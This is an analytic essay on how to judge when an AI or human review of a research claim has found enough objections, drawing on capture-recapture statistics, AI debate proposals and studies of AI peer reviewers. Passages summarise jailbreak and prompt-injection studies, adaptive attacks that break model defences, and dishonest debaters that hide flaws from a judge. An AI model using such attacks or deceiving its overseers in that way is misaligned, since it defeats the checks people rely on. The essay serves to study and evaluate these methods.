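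Too little overlap causes the opposite error. The review method in *IACDM* uses 19 "lenses", each directed at a different aspect of a project, and only 41 of the 171 pairs of lenses had any defect in common. Applying capture-recapture to two such lenses could give an enormous estimate of unfound defects just because the lenses cover different things. False matches and missed matches between lists also cause errors, since the estimate depends on the number of items in common.

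### When a different reviewer finds more

A Good-Turing estimate or a rule-of-three bound applies only to the source that was sampled. Böhme notes that the statistical claims about AFL hold only for inputs that AFL can generate. Similarly, a different reviewer may immediately find new kinds of objection, even if the first reviewer has stopped finding any.

Data in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) show this. The researchers tested five configurations of older Claude models on finding security flaws in ten small JavaScript projects, running each configuration five times on each project. They compared the results with 44 findings from a conventional code scanner sold by their company, Snyk. That list is neither complete nor independent, but it is fixed, so it can be used to identify findings that one configuration reports and another does not.

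The models also made 161 distinct reports that were not on Snyk's list, and 80 of these appeared in only one of the five runs. By the Good-Turing method, another round of 50 scans would produce about 71 such reports, about 16 of them (23%) new to the configuration that made them. Some of these reports were false alarms, so this is an estimate of new reports rather than new flaws, but it still shows that five runs had not exhausted what the models could produce.

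Claude Opus 4.6 Medium was far more consistent. It matched the same 25 of the 44 findings on Snyk's list in every run. It also made five reports that were not on the list, each in at least two runs. Since no report appeared in only one run, the Good-Turing estimate of new reports in a sixth run is zero. But two configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 each matched 36 of the 44. An evaluator who used Opus alone would have had excellent evidence that more runs of it would find nothing new, but no evidence that its findings were complete.

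Test sets are limited in the same way. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorted attacks on language models into 24 combinations of target and technique, and mapped three major benchmarks onto them. The benchmarks shared no combinations and together covered at most a quarter of the 24. A developer who finds few new failures on one of these benchmarks therefore learns nothing about the attacks covered by the other two. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many failures remain either, because its formula divides by the overlap, which is zero here.

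### Searches that learn as they go

The estimates also assume that each draw is independent of earlier ones and comes from the same distribution. A good critic violates both assumptions by using each objection to find the next. Someone who notices that the tutoring study covered two schools will ask whether the schools differed and then compare the pupils within each school.

AFL works in a similar way, by building on inputs that reached new parts of the program, so it can reach areas that could not be predicted from its earlier results. In Böhme's experiment, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

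Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. In a fuzzer that learns from its results, the probability of finding a particular error can increase over time, but the standard estimates assume that it stays constant. Böhme and colleagues found that these estimates systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who relies on them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The paper introduces new estimators that correct for this, but they are designed for fuzzers, and it is unclear how to adapt them to a critic whose strategy changes in less regular ways.

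Learning can also make a search narrower. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studied red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, using an AI attacker that learned from its successes. By the twelfth round of each of three runs, the attacks aimed at a given behaviour were 37% to 39% less varied by the study's measure, but they succeeded more often. Part of the drop in variety reflected changes in the length of the attacks. When such an attacker stops producing new kinds of attack, it may just be repeating the ones that work.

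Repetition alone can make the Good-Turing estimate completely wrong. Suppose the AI reviewer states every objection in three different ways before moving on. After 99 draws it has raised 33 kinds of objection, each exactly three times. No kind appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next objection is new is 0%, although it is certain to be new. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) proves that the error need not disappear as the number of draws grows when the draws come in repeated blocks like these.

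Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program with one long branch that inputs rarely reach. After 99 runs, 4 parts of the program have appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 4%. The 100th run enters the long branch and raises that count to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 1,021%, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one part that has appeared exactly once. There are 3 such runs, so the estimate is 3%.

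On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. A tester who stopped at a given threshold would have wasted seven times as much time with Good-Turing. For an AI reviewer that lists several related objections in each run, the equivalent is to count the runs that contain a unique objection instead of the unique objections themselves. This accounts for clustered objections, but not for a reviewer that keeps raising the same objections across runs.

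### What a stopping rule lets the evaluator say

Evaluators can use these numbers to decide when to end a search. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an AI agent. If a 2% chance that a future conversation reaches a situation not yet in the data is acceptable, collection can stop after 150 conversations in a row with nothing new. The paper adds that the 95% confidence level is only approximate if someone checks after every conversation, and that the count must restart if the mix of tasks changes.

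Checking continuously can mislead because a long search offers many chances for a run of draws with no new kind of objection. If each draw had a just over 2% chance of producing a new kind, a reviewer would have less than a 5% chance of seeing none in a batch of 150 chosen in advance. But a reviewer who kept drawing until 150 in a row produced nothing new would eventually succeed, after about 1,000 draws on average. An evaluator should therefore fix the number of draws beforehand or use a method designed for repeated checking.

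*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that a security assessor could estimate the chance that an attacker finds a flaw the assessor missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. Such a certificate would have to state the conditions it depends on. The AI reviewer could likewise report: "We generated 300 independent objections with this model and these instructions, and found a good reply to each. If our judgements of the replies are correct, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the objections this procedure generates are sound." If the reviewer also gives a Good-Turing estimate, it should say how it sorted the objections into kinds.

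That statement gives a rate for one procedure, so the editor cannot infer from it a 99% chance that there is no sound objection to the tutoring conclusion. The rate does help the editor decide what to do next. If the next objection has a 5% chance of being a new kind, the reviewer needs to raise about 20 more to find one, and at 0.5% it needs about 200. Once the search is that slow, the editor will probably learn more by giving the paper to a different reviewer, as someone using Opus would have learned more by switching to Sonnet.

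## How strong an objector the conclusion has faced

A different reviewer will find more objections only if it is skilled at finding them. Suppose one tutoring study survives 300 objections from a model, none of them about how the researchers chose their pupils, while another survives 10 from a statistician who spent a week with the data. The second study has probably faced the harder test. An evaluator therefore needs some measure of the objector's skill and effort as well as a count of objections.

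### Defensibility as a ratio of power

One proposal, called bounded defensibility, is to have AI systems debate a position many times and see how strong an opponent has to be to beat it. A debater's power is its computation multiplied by its efficiency, so it can gain power by thinking for longer or by using the same time better. The defensibility of a position A is

δ(A) = the smallest d such that some opponent with d times the defender's power reliably beats A.

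The opponent may argue for any position. "Reliably" means that the opponent wins by a statistically significant margin over many independent debates. If δ(A) is 10, an opponent needs at least ten times the defender's power to win reliably, and if δ(A) is 0.1, a tenth is enough.

Suppose an editor tests the tutoring conclusion against four opponents:

| Opponent's power | What it argues | Result |
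|---|---|---|
| Same as the defender's | The sample was too small | Loses |
| 2 times | The test resembled the programme's exercises | Loses |
| 4 times | The pupils had volunteered | Loses |
| 8 times | The school explains the gap | Wins |

The win shows that the conclusion's defensibility is at most 8. The three losses don't show that it is more than 4, because an opponent no stronger than the defender might have won with the comparison between schools, which needs only a few averages from the paper's appendix. Defensibility would then be 1 or less. A lower limit requires that no position at all would win with less power, which brings back the closure assumption.

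A short run of debates can mislead an editor about even the upper limit. An evenly matched opponent has about a 3% chance of winning five debates in a row, and an editor who tries four such opponents has a 12% chance of seeing at least one do it. A short trial can also hide a real advantage, since an opponent that wins 60% of its debates will win five in a row only 8% of the time.

The definition also assumes that only the ratio of the two powers matters, which seems doubtful. Two weak debaters might only ever argue about sample size, whereas two strong ones would both notice the schools, and the defender would have no reply. The conclusion would then look safe in the first debate only because the debaters were weak. An evaluator should therefore report the defender's strength as well as the ratio.

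Efficiency is also hard to measure. An editor can count the computation a reviewer uses, but has to infer its efficiency from results, for example by timing two reviewers as they look for errors planted in other papers. If one finds them in a quarter of the time the other takes, it is four times as efficient on errors of that kind, but perhaps not on others.

### Fixed lists and objectors that adapt

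An objector who studies the defence can also be stronger, because they can raise follow-ups that a fixed list of objections doesn't contain. For example, someone who hears that both groups of pupils had been improving at the same rate before the programme began can ask whether that was true in each school.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences for AI models using stronger attacks. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which get a model to produce harmful material, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material that a model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. Attackers who adapted to the defence and had plenty of computation succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set but 96% of the adaptive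 ones.

Attackers also did better when they knew how the defence worked. Against one system, attacks succeeded 95% of the time with that knowledge and 76% without it. Even the most resistant of the four filters in the study failed 71% of the time.

These percentages do not apply to research conclusions, because an attacker can use any input that makes a model misbehave, while an objector needs a sound objection, and the conclusion may have none. In both cases, though, success against a fixed list can be very weak evidence of success against someone who adapts. Researchers who know a journal's checklist can prepare an answer to every question on it, much as a developer can train a model on known attacks.

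Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took, so their results don't give a defensibility ratio. They argue that a defence should not count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day, and that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". An editor can be less strict. Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter has some value even if it stops only unsophisticated attacks. A review that catches only ordinary mistakes has some value too, provided nobody assumes it catches more.

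### When two success rates can be compared

On a selected set of cases, the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time and human attackers 100%. People may well have been the stronger attackers in 2025, but the human figure combines the results of more than 500 competition participants, so any one person would not necessarily have succeeded every time.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

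In one of their examples, a published comparison, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. For each harmful request, the new attack collected 392 answers from the model, and the researchers counted a success if the most promising answer was harmful. The older attack got one answer per request. If every answer had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer among 392. The gap in scores could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

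Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 ordinary requests 50 times each, with no special attack, to a model that an earlier study had rated among the safest. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attacks' apparent skill was due to repetition.

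Errors by the judge can create a difference where there is none. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge counts) × a + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − a).

Suppose the actual success rate of attacks on each of two systems is 50%. On the first system, the judge labels 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it labels 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, yet the second looks safer by 14 percentage points.

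The test items can also be at fault. In one set of ten requests that were supposed to break a provider's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation, so a model that answered the other nine was not necessarily unsafe. Reviews can err in the opposite direction, making a conclusion look robust because it survived many trivial objections, such as complaints about chart labels.

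If 2% of the objections to one study succeed and 5% of the objections to another do, an editor cannot infer that the first study is more robust. The first study's objector may have had fewer tries at each objection or raised more trivial ones, or its judge may have been easier to satisfy. The same is true of defensibility figures from different laboratories.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the objector a reason to search hard. Two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who wins, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debaters can focus on one disputed step, which may be all the judge has to check. If a motivated and capable objector fails to find a flaw, that seems to be good evidence that there is none.

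In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem they had found when testing debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges, and almost every range will really contain no factor, so a judge who checks a few of them will find nothing wrong.

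An honest argument can look the same to the judge, because the judge finds no error in any step and the dishonest opponent says there must be one but cannot say where.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the test for primes. But they thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they saw no way to tell these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. Two already had around 30 steps with less than half the argument laid out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict.

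Something similar could happen with the tutoring study. Suppose the paper's result depends on 200 decisions about how to clean and analyse the data, and a much larger trial then finds no benefit. The editor and the AI reviewer may both be convinced that one of those decisions was wrong without being able to say which. The trial is a rebutting objection, so the conclusion should not stand. But a reviewer that counts only the flaws it can identify would report that the analysis had survived every objection.

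Barnes and Christiano conclude that a failed search for flaws deserves trust only when checking steps at random would probably have found one. This happens when the argument is short enough to check, or so well supported that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### How an objector can win without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the objector's task. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each smaller claim is. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges the last claim.

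The prover's reward grows with the size of the error it correctly identifies in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the prover offers 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 1% chance of being false. Any step the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the reward is very small. If the prover divides that step into 100 more and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point, so the estimator wins by assigning probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

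Vague doubt works against the estimator, though, because if it gives a true step only a 50% chance, an honest prover can pick that step and collect a large reward. Rewards also grow from round to round, so an honest prover who loses points early can recover them once the estimator contradicts itself or human judgement proves it wrong.

This is a problem for honest arguments that need every step to be right. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance. A correct argument can therefore look probably wrong even when the estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point.

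Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable under small errors in the claims already made, whereas the stability of a verdict in an argument graph concerns new arguments. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of changing, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of changing, so small errors have small effects when ρ is low.

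Suppose the main claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The claim would be overturned if about a quarter of the supportive studies were wrong. If someone chose that quarter at random, each supportive study would have a 25% chance of changing and the main claim would certainly change, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps, changing one step at random overturns the conclusion but gives each step only a 1% chance of changing, so ρ is 100.

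An honest prover may lose if it can find only unstable arguments for a true conclusion. A dishonest prover still cannot gain on average from an unstable argument, so the method errs on the side of rejecting conclusions. A rejection may therefore mean only that the argument was unstable. Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker such as Lean.

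The paper also gives an example of a flaw that was hard to see. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error.

### What a stable argument saves the checker

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions, so the debate may still miss a particular false conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that works for each question separately. The defender divides its claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The objector can win at once by showing that the division is too sensitive to error. Otherwise, the objector picks a smaller claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that claim.

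Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but most do not. Then at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. If the objector picks a paper at random from those said to support the claim, it has at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one. If the defender instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could erase the majority, and the objector might have to check all 50 to find it.

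These chances multiply when claims are divided repeatedly. If ρ is at most 4 at each of three levels, one run of the debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64, whatever the defender does. The chance that at least one of 191 independent runs exposes it is over 95%. Each run needs at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements.

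Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. When ρ is at least 4 at every level and the claims at the bottom are all different, any such method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgements.

This lets an evaluator calculate a minimum detection probability before the search begins, whereas in most reviews it has to estimate that probability from past performance. But the calculation depends on the human judgements being correct and on everyone agreeing how the smaller claims settle the larger one, which is harder to achieve for a tutoring study than for a count of papers.

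It also shows where a review needs full checking. The AI reviewer's verdict depends on all 12 of its replies, so ρ is 12. If one reply is bad, an editor who checks one at random has a 1 in 12 chance of finding it and would have to check all 12 to be sure. If nine trials had tested the programme and six had found a benefit, the majority would disappear only if at least two of the six were wrong. In that case, an editor who checked one of the six at random would have at least a one in three chance of finding a faulty trial. Checking a few items at random therefore makes sense for the trials but not for the replies.

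### Why the claim needs a date

A conclusion that withstands today's objectors may not withstand next year's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier chart showed this length doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

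If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put yearly growth between about 6.6 and 10 times. The figures for individual models were less certain, and the available data could not show whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

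Task length does not measure skill at finding objections. Newsroom America also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models may therefore improve more slowly at finding objections that take judgement than at finding errors in code or arithmetic, which a program can check.

Even so, a published paper stays the same while its critics improve. Suppose the tutoring conclusion loses to an opponent with eight times the defender's power, and ordinary AI reviewers become eight times as powerful within a year. Any reader could then use a reviewer as strong as an opponent that was exceptional when the editor ran the test. Better models could also help the paper's defenders reply, but they couldn't change how the researchers chose their pupils.

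A failed search for objections becomes weaker evidence as models improve, because its value depends on how capable the reviewer was. A sound objection or a proof checked by Lean stays valid however much models improve. If the editor has kept the paper's data, the simplest way to renew an old verdict is to give the data to a newer model and see whether it finds a thirteenth objection.

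## How well AI evaluators find and judge objections

The editor needs to know how likely a newer model is to find the thirteenth objection to the tutoring study. The detection probability depends partly on how often a reviewer raises a sound objection. Researchers usually measure this by planting faults in papers and counting how many the reviews mention.

### Papers with faulty reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether AI reviewers notice when a paper's claims do not follow from its results. They started with 133 papers that major AI conferences had accepted, on the assumption that most were sound. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, worked out which results supported which conclusions and findings. It then broke one of these links and edited the paper to match, in one of three ways:

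- It turned a correlation into a claim about causes, reversed a causal claim, or removed a condition that limited a claim.
- It added an invented result to a conclusion, such as a further improvement that no experiment had shown.
- It weakened or reversed a result that a conclusion depended on, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

Turning a correlation into a causal claim produces a paper much like the tutoring study.

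Three researchers checked 92 of the altered papers and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. They often disagreed about individual edits, so some of the planted faults were debatable.

An AI review can also change for trivial reasons, so Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the 391 faulty copies with reviews of 540 copies they had given only harmless edits, such as British spelling or a different layout. Reviewers that noticed the faults should have made more comments about soundness and fewer positive statements about the faulty copies, and given them lower scores. None of the 12 automatic reviewers showed a significant difference on any of these measures.

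Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that reused the review of the original paper, added a comment about the planted fault and lowered the score. Its reviews differed significantly on all three measures, so the measures were sensitive enough to show an effect. But the experiment measured average effects, so it doesn't give a detection rate, and a reviewer that caught one fault in ten might have gone unnoticed. The models it tested are now well out of date.

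*ProReviewer* (2026) measured how often AI systems detect faults, using 115 papers from the same collection with one fault each. A fault counted as detected if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system, also called ProReviewer, detected 27%, and three others detected 15% to 21%. Those three detected only 9% or 10% of the altered findings, the group that includes false causal claims. In some of ProReviewer's failures, more searching would not have helped, because the system had noted the fault in its working log but left it out of the review.

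### Errors in methods, numbers and citations

AI reviewers do better on other kinds of faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models soon caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting information. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

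The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been less than a 2% chance that even one error escaped all 11 systems on the leaderboard. Seven did, and all were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that some might be missing.

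This is a bad sign for the tutoring study, because its paper does not report how the researchers chose the pupils. A reviewer can spot a contradiction by comparing two passages, but it can spot an omission only if it knows what should have been there.

The top score also came with 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of them were right. A reviewer that complains about everything will catch many planted errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the reviewers clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. These are some of the detection rates for astrophysics, in per cent:

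| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves. It has to retrieve and read the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citation errors. Claude Code did best on numbers by writing short programs to check them. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all the errors, about five times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. An editor who knows only that "an AI" reviewed a paper therefore knows very little about how likely the AI was to catch an error.

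An evaluator can have a good overall detection rate and still miss most errors of one type. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions missed more than four in five citation errors, though it caught most errors of every other type. It did better in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, catching well over half of the citation errors.

### How AI and human reviewers differ

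An editor mainly wants to know about real objections, which, unlike planted errors, have no known answer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, each of which could make up to five per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

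The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer of each paper, but they raised more significant points. 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human, but 60.0% met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human on this combined measure. All three models did better than the lowest-rated human.

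A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised about 26% of them. By capture-recapture reasoning, the overlap between the human reviewers suggests that one human finds at most about a quarter of the possible criticisms, so a human review is a poor substitute for a complete list. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched no human criticism, and 82% of those were correct.

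One AI reviewer found 36.3% of the human criticisms that met all three standards, and three together found 59.2%. Three independent reviewers with the same average rate would have found about 74%. The shortfall fits the other evidence that models overlook the same things. Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from human reviewers.

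The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they lacked knowledge of what a field accepts as normal. One AI review criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing material that researchers at CERN usually keep internal. AI reviewers can miss real omissions, but another common error was to report something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5's review of an air pollution paper included the objection that a known bias had not been corrected, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

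### When a review can stop

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, try to reduce both major omissions and major overcritiques. A major omission is an objection that could change a paper's main claims but that the review misses or fails to resolve. A major overcritique is a serious objection that the review keeps when it should have dropped or narrowed it, such as a claim that a model was tested on its own training data when the paper shows that it was not.

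EquiReview-R starts from an existing AI review. It checks each objection against the evidence in the paper and keeps, narrows, merges or drops it. It then searches for missing objections twice, once without looking at the review and once for topics the review has not covered. Finally, it decides whether to stop, continue or refer the paper to someone with more information or expertise.

AI reviewers often don't check the objections they raise, so it makes sense to check the existing ones first. In one set of reviews, 96.3% of the objections had not yet been supported, narrowed or rejected. A long list of unchecked objections shows that a reviewer can raise objections, but not that it can judge them.

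On 271 new papers, EquiReview-R cut the share of papers with a major overcritique from 15.5% to 8.1%. The share was 17.3% for a comparison system that used about the same amount of computation to generate more objections. EquiReview-R reduced the share of papers with a major omission only slightly, from 14.4% to 12.5%.

EquiReview-R stopped on 142 of the 271 papers (52.4%), and eight of those (5.6%) had a major omission. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 9.9%. The implied omission rate among the papers on which it did not stop is about 20%, so the stopping rule does separate safer cases from riskier ones.

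The bound applies only to recent AI papers on which the system chose to stop, judged from the main text alone. It counts only omissions that a separate, fixed search found and that a panel of GPT-5.6 models accepted as valid and major. If this process would detect an omission in only half of the papers that have one, the upper bound doubles to about 20%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share errors because they belong to one model family.

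Stopping also means only that the review seems complete, so a paper may still have several fatal objections against it at that point. If the authors then answer them all, the editor has some reason to think that few major objections are missing. But reviews might omit major objections at a different rate for papers whose listed objections all have good answers than for other papers.

In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of papers, one version with a planted issue and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the planted issues and raised false concerns in 3.3% of the clean versions. That detection rate is much closer to what an editor needs, but only for issues like the planted ones.

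### Whether AI judges recognise a good objection

A reviewer that raises a sound objection can still dismiss it. AI safety testers face a similar problem when they use a model to judge whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels, using 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. When attackers asked for harmful material directly, one judge was right 45% of the time about one model's answers and 58% about another's.

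Changing how strict the judges were would not have solved the problem. For one model's answers, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

These cases were difficult because another automatic judge had flagged every answer as harmful before people labelled it. That left out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges would probably be more accurate on ordinary answers, but an editor needs a judge mainly for difficult objections. The selection also left out any harmful answers that the first judge missed, so the study does not show how often judges overlook harm. The judges were small specialised models, and a current general model might do better.

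Adding more judges did not solve the problem either. For several kinds of harmful request, the four judges were almost unanimous and still consistently wrong. Some attacks also looked more successful than they were, because they were repeated until the judge wrongly counted a success. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake when it judges its own replies to objections. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies and tries up to 20 replies to a sound objection, it has about a 64% chance of accepting a bad one, assuming its errors are independent.

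Kim and colleagues tested AI models on a task closer to the editor's, judging individual criticisms of papers. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than two scientists agreed with each other. But most of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that approved all of them would have done about as well. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can identify incorrect criticisms.

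Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 172 defeaters, or objections, that GPT-4 had written for two safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. One case concerned a car's cruise control and the other the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers rated whether each defeater clearly stated the flaw, its location and why it mattered.

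The two reviewers agreed only weakly, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.44 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the cruise control case, they rated 75 explanations of why a flaw mattered. One reviewer gave the top mark to 55 and the other to 50, but they gave the same rating to only 42 of the 75, about as many as chance would produce. An editor could therefore get a different list of good objections from each reviewer, though of similar length.

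Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to rate the defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.84 against the two reviewers taken together, but between 0.43 and 0.69 against either one alone. The classifier gave the top mark to 40 of 42 explanations in the cruise control test set, so it was consistent mainly because it rarely found fault. A classifier that gives nearly every explanation the top mark would not help an editor decide which objections to take seriously.

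### Letting a person accept or reject each objection

In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a system for building knowledge bases, a person makes the final decision. An expert states what they accept and deny about a subject. A language model then looks for tensions, which are sets of these statements that the expert cannot consistently hold together. The expert can accept a tension and withdraw or refine a statement, or contest the tension and keep their position. Only accepted tensions enter the knowledge base.

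Suppose the tutoring researchers claim that the two groups of pupils were comparable but say they did not check the pupils' earlier scores. The model might flag these positions as conflicting. The researchers could accept this and weaken their claim, or reply that they compared the groups in another way.

A mistaken suggestion usually wastes only a little of the expert's time. But if the model misses a tension, the expert cannot accept or contest it, and has no sign that anything is missing. Allen recognises this problem and leaves it for future work. Even if the expert judges every suggestion perfectly, the probability of detecting a real tension can be no higher than the probability that the model raises it.

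The expert may also reject a valid objection, especially one that threatens their own position. The only evidence so far is a single conversation about a standard for recording where data comes from. It produced a knowledge base that matched several of the standard's documented design decisions. Allen presents this as an illustration rather than an evaluation, so it gives no rate for missed or wrongly rejected objections.

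### Checks that a flawed paper can pass

An AI reviewer can also run automatic checks on a paper and count how many the paper passes. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts this for basic integrity problems, such as plagiarism, invented citations or results that the authors' code does not reproduce. Hullman objects to using checks of robustness, replication or preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data) to decide whether research is good, unless the tool's developers explain what a pass is supposed to show.

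Suppose an AI reviewer analyses the tutoring data in 100 reasonable ways and finds a benefit in 95. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the programme works, because nobody drew the analyses at random from a population of possible analyses, and they may all have the same flaw. If none compares pupils within each school, all 95 positive results could come from differences between the schools. A real effect can also fail such a check, for example because the study was too small to show it reliably.

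Once a check affects which papers journals accept, researchers have a reason to write papers that pass it. Hullman doubts that human oversight solves this, because people tend to rely on a system's warnings, and the choice of warnings affects what they look at. If a tool's developers cannot explain what a warning means, a reviewer is unlikely to know either.

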